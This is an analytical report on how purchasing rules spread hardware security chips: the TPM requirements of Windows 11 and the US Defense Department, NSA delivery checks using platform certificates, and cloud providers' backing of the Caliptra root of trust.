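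The later surveys are a better test of whether the Windows 11 requirement led people to turn on TPMs they already owned. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of workstations failing the processor test fell by about 24% a year. Changing a setting can't make a processor pass, so this is roughly the rate at which companies replaced old PCs. The share without a passing TPM fell slightly faster, by about 27% a year.

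Up to late 2023, the difference seems to have come mostly from companies buying new machines, many of which they would have bought anyway, although switching on dormant TPMs could also have produced it. If many companies had been switching on TPMs, the group with TPMs incompatible or off should have shrunk faster than the group with failed TPMs. Instead, the first group shrank by about two-fifths and the second by more than half. With HotHardware's version of the 2021 split, the first group hardly shrank at all. Dochy also attributes the improvement to the replacement of old machines.

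### Servers, which the 2016 rule left out

Servers give some idea of what happens without a certification mandate. In the 2021 survey, only 1.49% of physical servers passed the TPM test, compared with 52.55% of workstations.

Microsoft's rule does not explain the whole gap. Business PCs often had TPMs before 2016, partly because of government purchasing, and companies buy and configure servers differently. In 2020 Microsoft described TPM and Secure Boot capabilities as "pervasive" on servers, although optional. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.49% figure, unless most servers could take a TPM but few had one installed and switched on. If so, the comparison again suggests that the mandate mattered mainly because it made a working TPM the default. The surveys leave out home PCs, where the rule probably did more to add TPMs that would not otherwise have been there.

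Microsoft ended the server exemption in stages. In June 2020, it announced that server platforms introduced after 1 January 2021 would need TPM 2.0 enabled by default to be certified for the next Windows Server (Arthur, 2020, *Windows Server vNext LTSC base Requirements changes related to Security*). A firmware TPM would be enough. Existing platforms could continue without TPM 2.0, and those that had it would get an extra label to help customers find them.

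By autumn 2022 only 2.35% of physical servers in Lansweeper's sample supported TPM 2.0. If every new server had complied from January 2021 and servers lasted five years on average, the share would have been around 30%. Exempting existing platforms therefore seems to have delayed TPM 2.0 adoption much more in servers than in PCs, perhaps because companies keep buying an established server platform for years.

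### From release to the end of Windows 10 support

Companies were slow to adopt Windows 11 even on machines that qualified. In October 2023, up to two-thirds of workstations met the requirements, but Windows 11 ran on only 8.35% of the devices Lansweeper scanned. Neowin's *Statcounter* (2023) reported Windows 11 on 26.66% of all Windows computers that November, so home users had probably moved sooner.

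Business use of Windows 11 then rose sharply as the end of Windows 10 support approached. Dochy (2025), in *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?*, found Windows 11 on 60.1% of more than 8 million business devices in September 2025, up from about 34% at the start of the year. The hardware requirements did not change in those months, so the approaching loss of security updates is a better explanation, along with companies replacing PCs that could not upgrade.

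Estimates for all Windows PCs come from StatCounter, and they are noisy. StatCounter put Windows 11 above 55% and Windows 10 at 41.71% at the end of October 2025, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* (2025). TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* later reported a decline in Windows 11's share. Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026) reported that Windows 11 rose more than 10 points in February 2026 to 72.78%, with Windows 10 at 26.27%. With about 1.4 billion Windows PCs in use, TechSpot's figure for 2021, some 145 million would have had to switch that month, so part of the jump must be measurement error. It seems safe to say only that by early 2026 a clear majority of Windows PCs ran Windows 11 and a large minority still ran Windows 10.

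Those remaining PCs include many whose owners could have upgraded and chose not to. In October 2023, 32.43% of business workstations failed the processor test. If that share kept falling by 24% a year, it was about 19% when support ended. Applying that share to the 1.3 billion Windows 10 PCs that TechSpot counted in 2021 gives a rough estimate of 245 million PCs that could not upgrade. The true number could easily be higher, because home users may keep old PCs longer than companies do. Some of these PCs could run Windows 11 through a manual installation, so "could not upgrade" here means that they did not meet Microsoft's requirements.

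### Whether the security gain justified the exclusions

Microsoft mainly argues that software cannot reliably protect keys and passwords from malware that has taken over the operating system. David Weston, its director of enterprise and operating system security, said the TPM puts keys and passwords "behind a hardware barrier". Microsoft (2021) said in August that it had based the requirements on an analysis of attacks it blocked in 2020, including 30 billion email threats and 6 billion threats to devices. It expected the TPM requirement to let users sign in without passwords and so reduce phishing.

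The attack totals are weak evidence for requiring a TPM, since they don't show how many of those attacks a TPM would have stopped. A TPM would do little, for example, to protect someone who opens a malicious attachment. Passwordless sign-in is a better reason for the requirement, because a TPM blocks repeated guessing, so even a short PIN can be safe.

Microsoft also had good reasons to prefer version 2.0. TPM 1.2 depends on SHA-1, an older algorithm that US agencies and large technology companies were abandoning, and its rules for locking out attackers varied between suppliers. But most of the Windows features in Microsoft's compatibility table did not require version 2.0. BitLocker disk encryption and Windows Hello sign-in could run without any TPM, and the feature that records startup software worked with version 1.2. Automatic device encryption was among the few that required 2.0.

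The argument for excluding older TPMs depends largely on uniformity. If every Windows 11 PC has a working TPM 2.0, Microsoft can turn on protections by default and other software makers can rely on the TPM being there. A mandate could in this way end the deadlock between hardware buyers and programmers. Manual installations and exempt systems make this uniformity somewhat less reliable, but they probably account for few PCs.

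Some of the exclusions were hard to defend. Microsoft was still selling its Surface Studio 2, which cost up to $5,000, with a processor missing from the original list. An Intel workstation chip launched in late 2018 for $2,999 used a platform with no built-in TPM. In his Tom's Hardware opinion piece, Avram Piltch suspected that Microsoft and PC makers wanted a reason to sell new computers. Some commenters saw no need for a TPM at home or worried about losing encrypted data if a motherboard failed. Backing up the recovery key protects against that loss, but users have to know they have one.

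Replacing a PC early costs its owner money and wastes a working machine. Keeping it on Windows 10 leaves it exposed once updates stop, which reduces the mandate's overall security gain. In September 2025, 39.9% of the business devices Lansweeper scanned were still not running Windows 11. Microsoft extended free security updates for Windows 10 into 2026, according to Novyny.LIVE. Some long-term editions have support until 2029, but Lansweeper had historically found these on fewer than 4% of Windows 10 devices.

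Most of these objections apply more strongly to the processor list than to the TPM requirement. Under the 2016 rule, PC makers had five years to put TPM 2.0 into new machines before Windows 11 depended on it. Microsoft had set no such rule for processors, and a PC bought new in 2017 could have a working TPM 2.0 and still fail the processor requirement.

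## The US Defense Department's TPM purchasing rules

Many business PCs had a TPM years before Microsoft required one, and government purchasing is one possible reason. The US Army bought laptops with TPMs in March 2006, and the Defense Department required the chip in new computers from July 2007. The department had little trouble buying such machines, but whether its rule changed what PC makers built is much less clear. The department also took many years to decide what to use the chips for.

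### The Army's early purchase

The Army began applying its TPM rule before publishing it. In July 2006, Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* reported that a mandate for all new Army computers would appear within weeks. The Army Small Computer Program, which buys the service's PCs, had already ordered Dell and Gateway laptops with TPM 1.2 in March. According to *Army to require TPM built-in security*, a trade report also circulated on the Infowarrior mailing list, the program's project director, Micki LaForgia, said the Army did not want to stock computers it would have to replace early, so its network command asked her office to start before the guidelines came out.

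The new laptops could not do much with the chip yet. Ed Velez, a chief technology officer in the Army, told Nextgov that "we are pre-positioned with the hardware" but that the Army had not fully integrated it with software. The main software expected to use the TPM was Windows Vista, through its BitLocker disk encryption. The Army left its older computers as they were. Nextgov reported that the whole Defense Department might adopt the requirement if the Army succeeded, and the department did so within a year.

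### The clause in the 2007 memo

On 3 July 2007 the Defense Department's chief information officer, John Grimes, issued the memo that contained its TPM rule, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*. The memo ordered staff to encrypt all unclassified data on laptops, handheld devices and removable drives unless the department had cleared it for public release. The TPM requirement came in the fourth paragraph and was easy to miss. Nextgov's *DOD expands encryption mandate* described the memo at length without mentioning the requirement.

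The memo's TPM paragraph covered more machines than its encryption rule. All new computers bought to support the department, such as servers, desktops, laptops and PDAs (handheld organisers), had to include TPM 1.2 or higher "where such technology is available". Anyone who bought a machine without a TPM when one was available had to justify this in writing to the official who approved the system's security. The memo took effect immediately.

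The phrase about availability made the rule easy to meet but limited its effect. If no supplier sold a certain kind of server or PDA with a TPM, the department could keep buying it without written justification, so suppliers had little reason to develop a version with the chip. Once one supplier offered a TPM, its competitors were at a disadvantage. The memo did not define "available", so a buyer could perhaps also argue that no model with a TPM met its other needs.

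The department was more demanding about encryption than about TPMs. It required PDAs to encrypt data even though many models could not meet the federal standard. It said it hoped to "motivate vendors" to comply, but expressed no similar hope about TPMs.

The memo also didn't require anyone to turn the TPM on. The Trusted Computing Group, the consortium behind the TPM standard, had advised manufacturers in 2005 to leave that choice to users, according to its paper *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*. Several major manufacturers responded by shipping PCs with the TPM off, and these PCs still complied with the memo.

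### Why the department wanted a chip it could not yet use

The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains the requirement as preparation for future uses of the TPM. Many future software products would use it, and many parts of the department wanted to use it later to protect data on mobile devices. The department would not add TPMs to machines it already owned, so any PC it bought without one would lack it until the PC was replaced.

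This reasoning works if the chip is cheap. Suppose a TPM added $5 to the price of a PC, and replacing a PC early because it lacked one would waste $250. Buying the chip is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 2%. The department only needed to know that some software would probably use the TPM during the machine's life, not which software.

Dark Reading's *A Tipping Point For The Trusted Platform Module?* describes BitLocker as the most widespread use of the TPM. In March 2008, however, the Department of Defense did not allow its staff to protect sensitive data with BitLocker, because it lacked validation under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products. The department would accept BitLocker once it was validated. Until then, offices generally had to buy encryption software through contracts the government had negotiated in June 2007, and the department's memo did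 not require that software to use a TPM.

The delay reduced the value of buying early. If the department's PCs lasted five years on average, only about a quarter of those it bought in mid-2007 were still in use in March 2014, when it next revised the rule and asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to identify uses for TPMs. Some offices presumably started using BitLocker in the meantime, but the TPMs in many of the retired machines had probably never been used.

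### Whether the rule pulled the market

TPMs were spreading before the Army placed its order. IBM had sold business PCs with such chips since 1999. By mid-2005 Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Lenovo, Gateway, Toshiba and Fujitsu-Siemens all offered them, according to eWeek. It also reported that the market research firm IDC expected TPM shipments to rise from about 20 million in 2005 to more than 250 million in 2010.

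IDC predicted worldwide sales of 207.7 million PCs for 2005, according to a separate eWeek report, so about a tenth of new PCs had a TPM that year. The 2010 TPM forecast would amount to roughly three-quarters of PC sales, judging by the totals IDC later projected for 2008 and 2011. The true 2010 figure may have been lower, but the forecast shows that analysts expected rapid growth before any military mandate.

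*Free Rootkit with Every New Intel Machine* (Koontz, 2007), a mailing-list post from four days before the memo, gives IDC's estimates by type of computer.

| Type of computer | Share with a TPM, 2005 | IDC forecast for 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laptops | 37% | 85% |
| Desktops | About 2% | 75% |
| Servers | 3% | 80% |

In August 2007, a month after the memo, Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* reported that virtually all computers shipped to corporate and government customers had a TPM. Brian Berger of Wave Systems said the base price already included the chip and that complying was, for the government, "like buying the next version of commercial desktops or laptops". Wave sold TPM software, so Berger had a reason to exaggerate. His estimate of 50 million TPM computers sold to date also fits poorly with the Trusted Computing Group's *Replacing Vulnerable Software with Secure Hardware*,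 which put the number at over 70 million before Microsoft began using the chip in Vista.

The Department of Defense confirmed in its FAQ that the TPM was readily available and "in most cases is standard on new computer equipment". The department was defending its own requirement, so it had no obvious reason to make that requirement look unnecessary.

The department was also a small part of the PC market. It had roughly three million service members, reservists and civilian staff. If each had one computer and the department replaced the computers every three years, it bought about a million a year. That is 0.4% of the 256.7 million PCs that IDC projected for 2007, according to eWeek's *PC Shipments Expected to Grow* (2007). Even if the department bought twice that many, its purchases alone could not have brought the market close to the tipping point in Ozment and Schechter's model.

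The best argument that procurement mattered is that a small buyer can have a larger effect if manufacturers add a feature to a whole product line instead of building a separate version for one customer. Some evidence supports this. Very few desktops had a TPM in 2005, but nearly all business desktops did by 2007, if Route Fifty was right. The Army's rule came in between. Government customers were also unusual in asking for the chip. In *Will end users ever generate pull-through demand for TPM?* (2008), a product manager who had struggled to sell TPMs in business PCs wrote that customers outside "military and other government accounts" did not know what one was.

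The product manager may have overstated the case, since the Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* also mentions tenders from large private companies. Manufacturers also had reasons to include the TPM without much demand. Suppliers had started building it into network chips and other parts that PCs already needed, which lowered its cost, and Microsoft had announced that Vista would use it. Clain Anderson of Lenovo told eWeek in 2005 that including the TPM would end up cheaper than leaving it out, and that parts makers in Taiwan already considered it necessary. eWeek did not list government orders among the causes. Prince (2007) reported that critics saw a push from vendors and a lack of interest from users, which also suggests that supply was driving adoption.

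Servers offer a rough test of whether military purchasing changed what manufacturers built by default. The department's rule covered servers from 2007, while Microsoft's certification rules did not require a TPM in new server platforms until 2021. If military purchasing had changed the default, servers should have had TPMs long before 2021. But NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) still described the server TPM as typically an add-on that the buyer had to specify. Hardly any servers passed Lansweeper's TPM test in 2021, although servers with TPM 1.2, which satisfied the department, would presumably have failed that test.

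The comparison is imperfect because companies often order servers part by part. A buyer who wants a TPM can add one without the manufacturer changing the servers it sells to other customers. That may be the main reason the department's rule had so little effect on the server market, and it suggests that procurement mandates spread a feature furthest when everyone buys the same model.

In the 2023 guide, NSA wrote that most business laptops and desktops had TPM 2.0 because Microsoft required it for Windows 8.1 and later. The Windows version is wrong for most machines, since Microsoft dropped the 8.1 requirement and brought it back for Windows 10. The credit to Microsoft is still significant because NSA is part of the Defense Department.

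The 2007 memo seems to have followed the market, and even inside the department its effect was probably modest. If 90% of the department's new PCs would have had a TPM without any rule, and PCs last five years on average, then starting from none, 57% of its PCs would have had one after five years without the rule, compared with 63% under full compliance. The Army's 2006 rule could have had a larger effect because fewer models had the chip then, and it may have encouraged manufacturers to finish a change they had already begun.

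### Why the chips stayed off

Turning TPMs on took more work than buying them, partly because somebody had to back up the keys in case a motherboard failed. Ali (2007), in *New DoD encryption mandate*, argued that organisations need software to back up the keys and move them to a new computer. Ali described a large company that had chosen to ignore the TPMs in its machines and had no backup programme. Its engineers put design documents in a TPM-protected vault, locked themselves out and lost the documents. The story is second-hand, but Dark Reading also called key management an obstacle to wide adoption.

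The 2007 memo required offices to have a way to recover encrypted data if the main system failed, so an office would have had to set up key recovery before using TPM-based encryption. The Department of Defense had no central funds for encryption products, and each part of the department had to pay for them from its own budget.

Windows 7 required manual steps at each PC to enable the TPM, a further obstacle for an organisation with hundreds of thousands of PCs. Windows 8 let administrators enable it remotely without a restart, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

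According to a white paper that Koontz quotes, IDC concluded in August 2006 that most TPMs would remain inactive because users were not asking for them. Sprague's later estimate that 1 to 2 percent were in use fits that prediction, but it covers all owners, and nobody seems to have published a separate figure for the Defense Department.

The department did not monitor TPMs closely. Its offices had to report by the end of 2007 on how they were implementing the memo, but the follow-up orders tracked encryption, with deadlines for reaching 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Written justifications for buying machines without TPMs went to the official who approved each system, so no central office had to count them. There seems to be no public audit of compliance with the TPM clause.

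### The 2014 revision

On 14 March 2014, the Department of Defense's Instruction 8500.01, *Cybersecurity* (2014), cancelled the memo and replaced its TPM clause. The new clause required suppliers to deliver computers with the TPM "turned on and ready for provisioning". For new purchases, this removed one of the steps that had kept the chips idle.

The 2014 clause named more types of device than the old one, including tablets and smartphones, but it applied only where the department's Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) required a TPM. The Defense Information Systems Agency writes these guides, which set configuration rules for particular products. The clause kept the exception for unavailable technology and the written justification. As written, it was narrower than the old rule, but it linked the purchase of a TPM to a reason for having one.

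The instruction also required NSA's director to identify uses for the TPM and plan how the department would adopt them. NSA published *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) more than ten years later. Zachary Blum, an NSA analyst, said in the agency's announcement that these uses had "long been undefined".

By then the STIGs required two kinds of protection that a TPM can provide. Devices that connected to a central account system had to use a TPM to protect login credentials. Many devices also had to encrypt stored data, but an office could use self-encrypting drives instead of a TPM. NSA only recommended other uses, partly because it thought some of them might make devices unavailable for certain missions.

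An office can comply with the purchasing rule even if it never uses the TPMs it buys. An organisation in that position submitted one of the questions in the 2024 document, and NSA replied that the instruction requires only buying TPMs where a STIG calls for them. Firmware TPMs and separate chips both count, but software-only TPMs do not. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a list of the department's security policies, still included the instruction in November 2025.

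### Using the TPM to check deliveries

One of the uses NSA proposed is to help buyers enforce their contracts. Its 2023 guide recommends an automated test of every server, laptop and desktop on arrival. The test checks that Secure Boot is on, that the TPM is active, and that the machine matches its Platform Certificate. A device that fails is defective, and the buyer returns it.

The Platform Certificate is a digitally signed record that the manufacturer creates while building the machine. It identifies the manufacturer, model and serial number, and lists the internal components. It may also contain information about a key unique to the machine's TPM, which ties the record to that machine. If a reseller changes the hardware, it should add a second certificate that records the change. On delivery, the buyer's software verifies the manufacturer's signature and compares the list with the parts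 it finds, which can reveal counterfeit machines and swapped components. NSA suggests running this check on an isolated network, in case the machine is compromised.

This gives the buyer much more control over suppliers than the 2007 memo did. The memo relied on purchasing staff to order the right model and explain any exceptions, whereas the test can detect a single machine that arrives with its TPM off. For this to work, the contract has to require the certificate and state that machines that fail the test are defective.

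The guide is advisory. NSA suggested that buyers start with pilot programmes and test random samples until the process was fully automatic. In 2023 it said that most manufacturers offered certificates, some only as an optional extra, but in 2024 it said only that some manufacturers produced them for specific business PCs and servers.

A matching list of parts does not prove that the firmware is sound. To check the firmware, the buyer has to compare the TPM's startup record with known-good values from the manufacturer. In 2024, the NSA reported that few vendors published these values.

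## Cloud providers' purchasing specifications for security chips

A server maker could satisfy the Defense Department by fitting TPMs only to the machines the department ordered. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, can ask for changes deeper in the machine because they buy servers in very large numbers and work directly with chip designers. Microsoft and Google have backed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into a processor or AI accelerator, since October 2022. It is hard to establish whether they require it, and few suppliers have named a product that contains it.

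### What a hyperscaler can demand

A supplier that ignores a large cloud provider's specification risks losing the order. Microsoft states in its Azure documentation that hardware suppliers must follow its security processes, such as design reviews and attempts to break into the firmware. Their products must also meet requirements that include secure startup, secure updates and support for TPM 2.0. The documentation gives no deadlines or penalties, which are presumably in the contracts.

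The size of the order matters because much of the cost of a new chip feature is design work. Suppose the design work costs F, the feature adds a to the cost of each chip, and a buyer wants Q chips that would each earn the supplier a profit of m without the feature. If the buyer will go elsewhere unless the feature is included, the supplier gains by adding it when (m − a)Q > F. With F = $20 million, m = $1,000 and a = $1, the order has to exceed about 20,000 chips. These figures are illustrative, but a hyperscaler can place an order of around that size alone, and a small cloud company usually can't.

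The calculation also assumes that the buyer can switch suppliers. Several companies make data-centre drives, so a buyer can drop one supplier, but far fewer make leading AI accelerators. A cloud company that rejected an accelerator because of its root of trust might find nothing comparable to buy.

Large buyers increase their influence by writing specifications together. *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* (Stenfort, Prewitt and colleagues, 2023) sets common requirements for solid-state drives on behalf of Meta, Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell. Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization* describes a similar effort with AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia to standardize GPU management, so that cloud companies no longer need special tools for each new accelerator.

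A hyperscaler also runs the machines it buys, so it can switch a feature on and make other systems depend on it. In 2022 Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, described Hydra, a new server management controller that could get temporary access to a debugging connection only after attesting that it was trustworthy. Microsoft could impose this condition in its own data centres, but it had no such control over Secure Boot on Windows PCs because their owners could turn it off.

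Adoption can be very fast when the buyer designs the chip. In November 2024 Microsoft said it would put its Azure Integrated HSM, a chip that protects encryption keys, into every new server from 2025, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Ignite 2024* (2024). *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a Microsoft presentation, listed the chip as deployed in all new Azure servers that year, and Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* repeats the claim.

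Microsoft's claim covers only new servers, and the company doesn't seem to have published the share of its whole fleet that has the chip. If every new server had the chip from January 2025, each server lasted exactly six years and the fleet stayed the same size, about 29% of Azure's servers would have it by October 2026. If the fleet had instead been growing steadily by 20% a year, the share would be about 41%.

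### From in-house chips to a shared design

Google and Microsoft first built roots of trust for their own servers, called Titan and Cerberus. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reports that both companies, along with HPE and Dell, used a separate chip to protect the server as a whole. Azure uses Cerberus to keep malware out of the baseboard management controller, a small computer in each server that lets staff manage the server remotely. Attackers want to control the baseboard management controller because it has privileged connections to the processor.

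Microsoft gave the Cerberus design in 2017 to the Open Compute Project, a group that Facebook and other large server buyers had set up in 2011 to standardise their hardware. In November 2020 the group released version 1.0 of a root-of-trust specification, which required devices to authenticate their firmware at startup, during updates and during recovery. Korolov (2020) reported in *Open Compute Project Releases Hardware Root of Trust Spec for Data Centers* that the specification followed 2018 guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. Early supporters included the chip companies Xilinx, Nuvia and Aspeed, and the startup Kameleon, which expected to have a compliant chip with Xilinx in 2021.

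The 2020 specification didn't produce a common design. SemiAnalysis understood that Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in the chips they bought, and that AMD, which had to supply both, pressed them to agree. *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* (Shah, 2022) quotes Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, as saying the industry had been "on a path to have a number of bifurcated solutions".

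AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra on 18 October 2022. The project gives chip designers a specification, the circuit as open-source code they can build into their own chips, and the firmware that runs on it. That December, CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium within the Linux Foundation, took over the open-source work (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* gives the dates and contents of versions 1.0 to 2.1.

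| Version | Date | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | October 2022 | First specifications, ready for prototypes |
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Device identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Corrections and faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | A fuller subsystem that can control startup; post-quantum signatures |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | Key management for storage drives |
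| 2.2 | On the October 2026 summit programme | Loading firmware over USB |

These dates apply to the design files. Chip makers then had to fit Caliptra into a processor, test it and manufacture it. In 2022 SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, which left little time after version 1.0.

### What Caliptra does when a chip starts

In the basic arrangement, which the specification calls passive mode, the surrounding chip keeps its own boot controller and Caliptra works alongside it.

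1. The chip powers on. Caliptra starts from its own read-only memory at the same time as the boot controller.
2. Caliptra derives a key from a secret stored in the chip. This key is the device's identity, and the manufacturer vouches for it with a certificate.
3. Caliptra checks the signature on its own updatable firmware, measures the firmware and derives a further key that depends on the result.
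4. The boot controller measures the rest of the chip's firmware and its settings, and sends the measurements to Caliptra for safekeeping.
5. When another system asks for an attestation, Caliptra signs the measurements and returns them for checking.

The key in step 3 has the form k = f(s, h(F)), where s is the secret, F is the firmware and h(F) is its measurement, a short number that changes if any part of the firmware changes. Altered firmware therefore can't reproduce the original firmware's key. This method, called DICE, ties Caliptra's statements to a particular chip running particular firmware.

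Step 4 is the weak point of passive mode. SemiAnalysis notes that the chip's own boot code is trusted and controls the order in which firmware loads. If that code has a flaw, Caliptra can sign a false measurement without detecting the problem. In the newer subsystem arrangement, Caliptra starts first and loads the firmware for a second controller, which handles chip-specific tasks.

The basic version leaves firmware repair to other parts of the machine. CHIPS Alliance argues that this does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access could defeat a repair function wherever the designers put it. Leaving repair out also made the block easier to fit into many kinds of chip.

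### Why the buyers wanted one design

Checking security hardware takes a lot of work, and errors are hard to fix once the hardware is in a data centre. Huffman and Prewitt (2024) told storage makers that existing ways of protecting drive keys varied in quality and were tedious to audit, and that fixes after deployment were "herculean". *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar Cavilla, 2022) gave the industry a similar message from the Open Compute Project, saying that one-off designs were less secure and that companies should treat security as "a base requirement, not a differentiator".

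If ten suppliers each have their own root of trust and four buyers audit all of them, the industry performs 40 full audits. With a shared design, the industry can audit the common block once and check how each of the ten suppliers connected it. Each supplier's chip still needs that check because CHIPS Alliance leaves physical countermeasures and much of the manufacturing work to the chip maker. The Open Compute Project reduced duplication further in 2023 with S.A.F.E., a scheme in which approved reviewers examine a product and publish a report.

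Consistency depends on suppliers not modifying the block. CHIPS Alliance intends them to use the code as is, and the project does not allow proprietary versions of the firmware. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis that management often adds functions to a security technology until it becomes bloated and weaker.

Caliptra has grown. In 2022 an engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that it occupied well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre chip, about a tenth of a percent of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. By the post's breakdown, nearly half of them belong to the post-quantum accelerator and the parts that turn the basic block into a full subsystem. Caliptra still takes up little of a large processor's area, but auditors now have more to check.

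Because the design is shared, an error in Caliptra's read-only code could also affect chips from many suppliers at once, and no firmware update could remove it. Bryankel argues that a single design lets companies concentrate their effort on strengthening it, and says outside firms formally verify each release. That argument seems good when the alternative is a dozen lightly tested designs, but it is less convincing for a company like Nvidia, which can afford to test its own design thoroughly.

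The cloud companies also had a commercial reason. Menting (2025), in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, notes that chip makers often charge extra for their own security features. Cloud companies want to offer them at cost, and using an open design gives them more control and causes less friction than imposing a proprietary one.

Some suppliers also had reason to welcome a common design. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Storage Security*, a presentation from the drive maker Seagate, VanderHoeven (2024) complained of "too many implementations and requirements". The presentation also described shared implementations from the Open Compute Project and CHIPS Alliance as a legitimate way to move faster than standards bodies.

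### How binding the requirement is

The claim that Microsoft and Google will insist on Caliptra comes from SemiAnalysis. After speaking to "a few engineers" at the 2022 announcement, it concluded that both companies would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the computing, networking, memory and storage-controller chips supplied to their data centres. The engineers may well have known their employers' plans, but in Shah's report from the same week, executives at both companies didn't say whether or when they would use Caliptra in their own cloud services.

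The companies' published statements since then are weaker than the SemiAnalysis prediction. Microsoft's rules for Azure suppliers do not name Caliptra. In a 2025 presentation, Kelly included it in Azure's security architecture but did not say that suppliers must use it. Contracts could require it, but they are private. Menting's statement that cloud companies "dictate the direction" is an analyst's view of their bargaining power and doesn't describe a particular rule.

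The closest thing to a public mandate is S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements that the Open Compute Project released in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes a review service from the testing company Keysight, summarises the rules. Accelerators need a root of trust that resists physical tampering. Servers and standalone accelerators must also meet platform rules, which require a dedicated root of trust. Caliptra is preferred but not required, so a supplier can comply with its own design.

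S.O.L.I.D. becomes a procurement mandate only when a buyer writes it into a contract. Missing a requirement does not automatically disqualify a product, since the reviewer can explain why it remains secure despite the gap. Some requirements also seem to exceed what suppliers can currently deliver. S.O.L.I.D. calls for version 1.5 or later of SPDM, the protocol that chips use to exchange attestation messages, but in August CHIPS Alliance (2026) was still describing a feature that it expected version 1.5 to add.

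Specifications for storage drives come closer to a firm requirement. A self-encrypting drive encrypts its contents with a media key, and anyone who extracts the key can read the data. Microsoft, Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm developed L.O.C.K. to isolate these keys in hardware. L.O.C.K. runs inside Caliptra, so a buyer that requires it also requires Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance designed L.O.C.K. to work with existing industry standards for encrypted drives, which makes it easier for buyers to demand. Samsung engineers were due to speak at the October 2026 summit about getting it through federal certification.

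The project's technical committee consists of the four founders, and major decisions need a three-quarters majority. If each founder has one vote, Microsoft and Google need either AMD or Nvidia to agree to a major change. In their own contracts, the two cloud companies could still demand more than the project requires.

### Products that contain Caliptra

In October 2025 Bryankel reported "broad adoption and steady momentum" since version 1.0 but named no products. On 1 December, just over three years after the announcement, Menting wrote that no vendor had announced an individual product line with Caliptra and expected the pace to pick up in 2026. Both accounts could be true if chip makers were working on unannounced products, or if the early users were cloud companies building chips for themselves.

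Axiado may be an exception. It describes a version of its server security chip, the TCU, that integrates Caliptra, and says it demonstrated the chip with two generations of AMD server processors. The table compares the chip with other recent hardware that has a root of trust or a related security chip.

| Hardware | Date | Time since October 2022 | What the company has disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
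| Axiado TCU | Undated | Unknown | Integrates Caliptra; demonstrated with AMD servers |
| Azure Integrated HSM | From 2025 | At least 2 years 2 months | Microsoft's own key-protection chip |
| OpenTitan chip in Chromebooks | March 2026 | 3 years 5 months | Google's other open-source root of trust |
| AMD MI455X accelerator | July 2026 | 3 years 9 months | Has a root of trust; design not named |

The chip most relevant to AI is the MI455X, part of a series that AMD launched on 23 July 2026 (AMD, 2026). In a white paper, AMD says the accelerator has a silicon root of trust and supports SPDM, but does not mention Caliptra. AMD co-founded the Caliptra project and had planned to adopt the technology soon after Microsoft and Google, so the MI455X may well contain it. However, there seems to be no public confirmation that any AI accelerator on sale by autumn 2026 contains Caliptra.

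Caliptra has taken far longer to reach products than the 13 months Secure Boot took, partly because it requires new silicon. Version 1.0 also came out 16 months after the announcement, so a chip maker waiting for a finished design couldn't have started in 2022.

The effect of hyperscaler demand would be uncertain even with confirmed products, because AMD, Intel and Nvidia already put their own security features into data-centre chips, and AI accelerators would probably have had roots of trust without Caliptra. Buyers could add a common design that outsiders can inspect. Counting every accelerator that has a root of trust would therefore exaggerate the effect of buyers' specifications.

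### Intel and the suppliers with their own designs

Intel was not among the founders when Caliptra launched in October 2022, although Microsoft announced a separate project with Intel the same day to secure the link between a processor and its TPM. The 2026 summit programme lists an Intel speaker on a panel about Caliptra and related technologies, but there seems to be no public date for Intel joining Caliptra.

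Menting lists Intel among the core members of CHIPS Alliance, but the consortium runs projects besides Caliptra. Federowicz reports in *Intel Joins The CHIPS Alliance To Promote AIB As An Open Standard* that Intel joined to share a technology for connecting chips within one package. Neither membership nor a place on a panel shows that an Intel processor contains Caliptra.

Menting reports that Nvidia has kept its own root of trust, with a proprietary design for each family of GPUs and data-processing chips, even though it co-founded Caliptra. Nvidia apparently wants to be able to offer both its own design and Caliptra. Hyperscalers probably have the least leverage with Nvidia, because they can hardly refuse the leading AI accelerators over a component whose function Nvidia already provides. Amazon uses its own Nitro system. In 2022 Shah noted that Amazon was one of the few large companies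 outside the Open Compute Project, so the group's specifications had no obvious influence on its purchasing.

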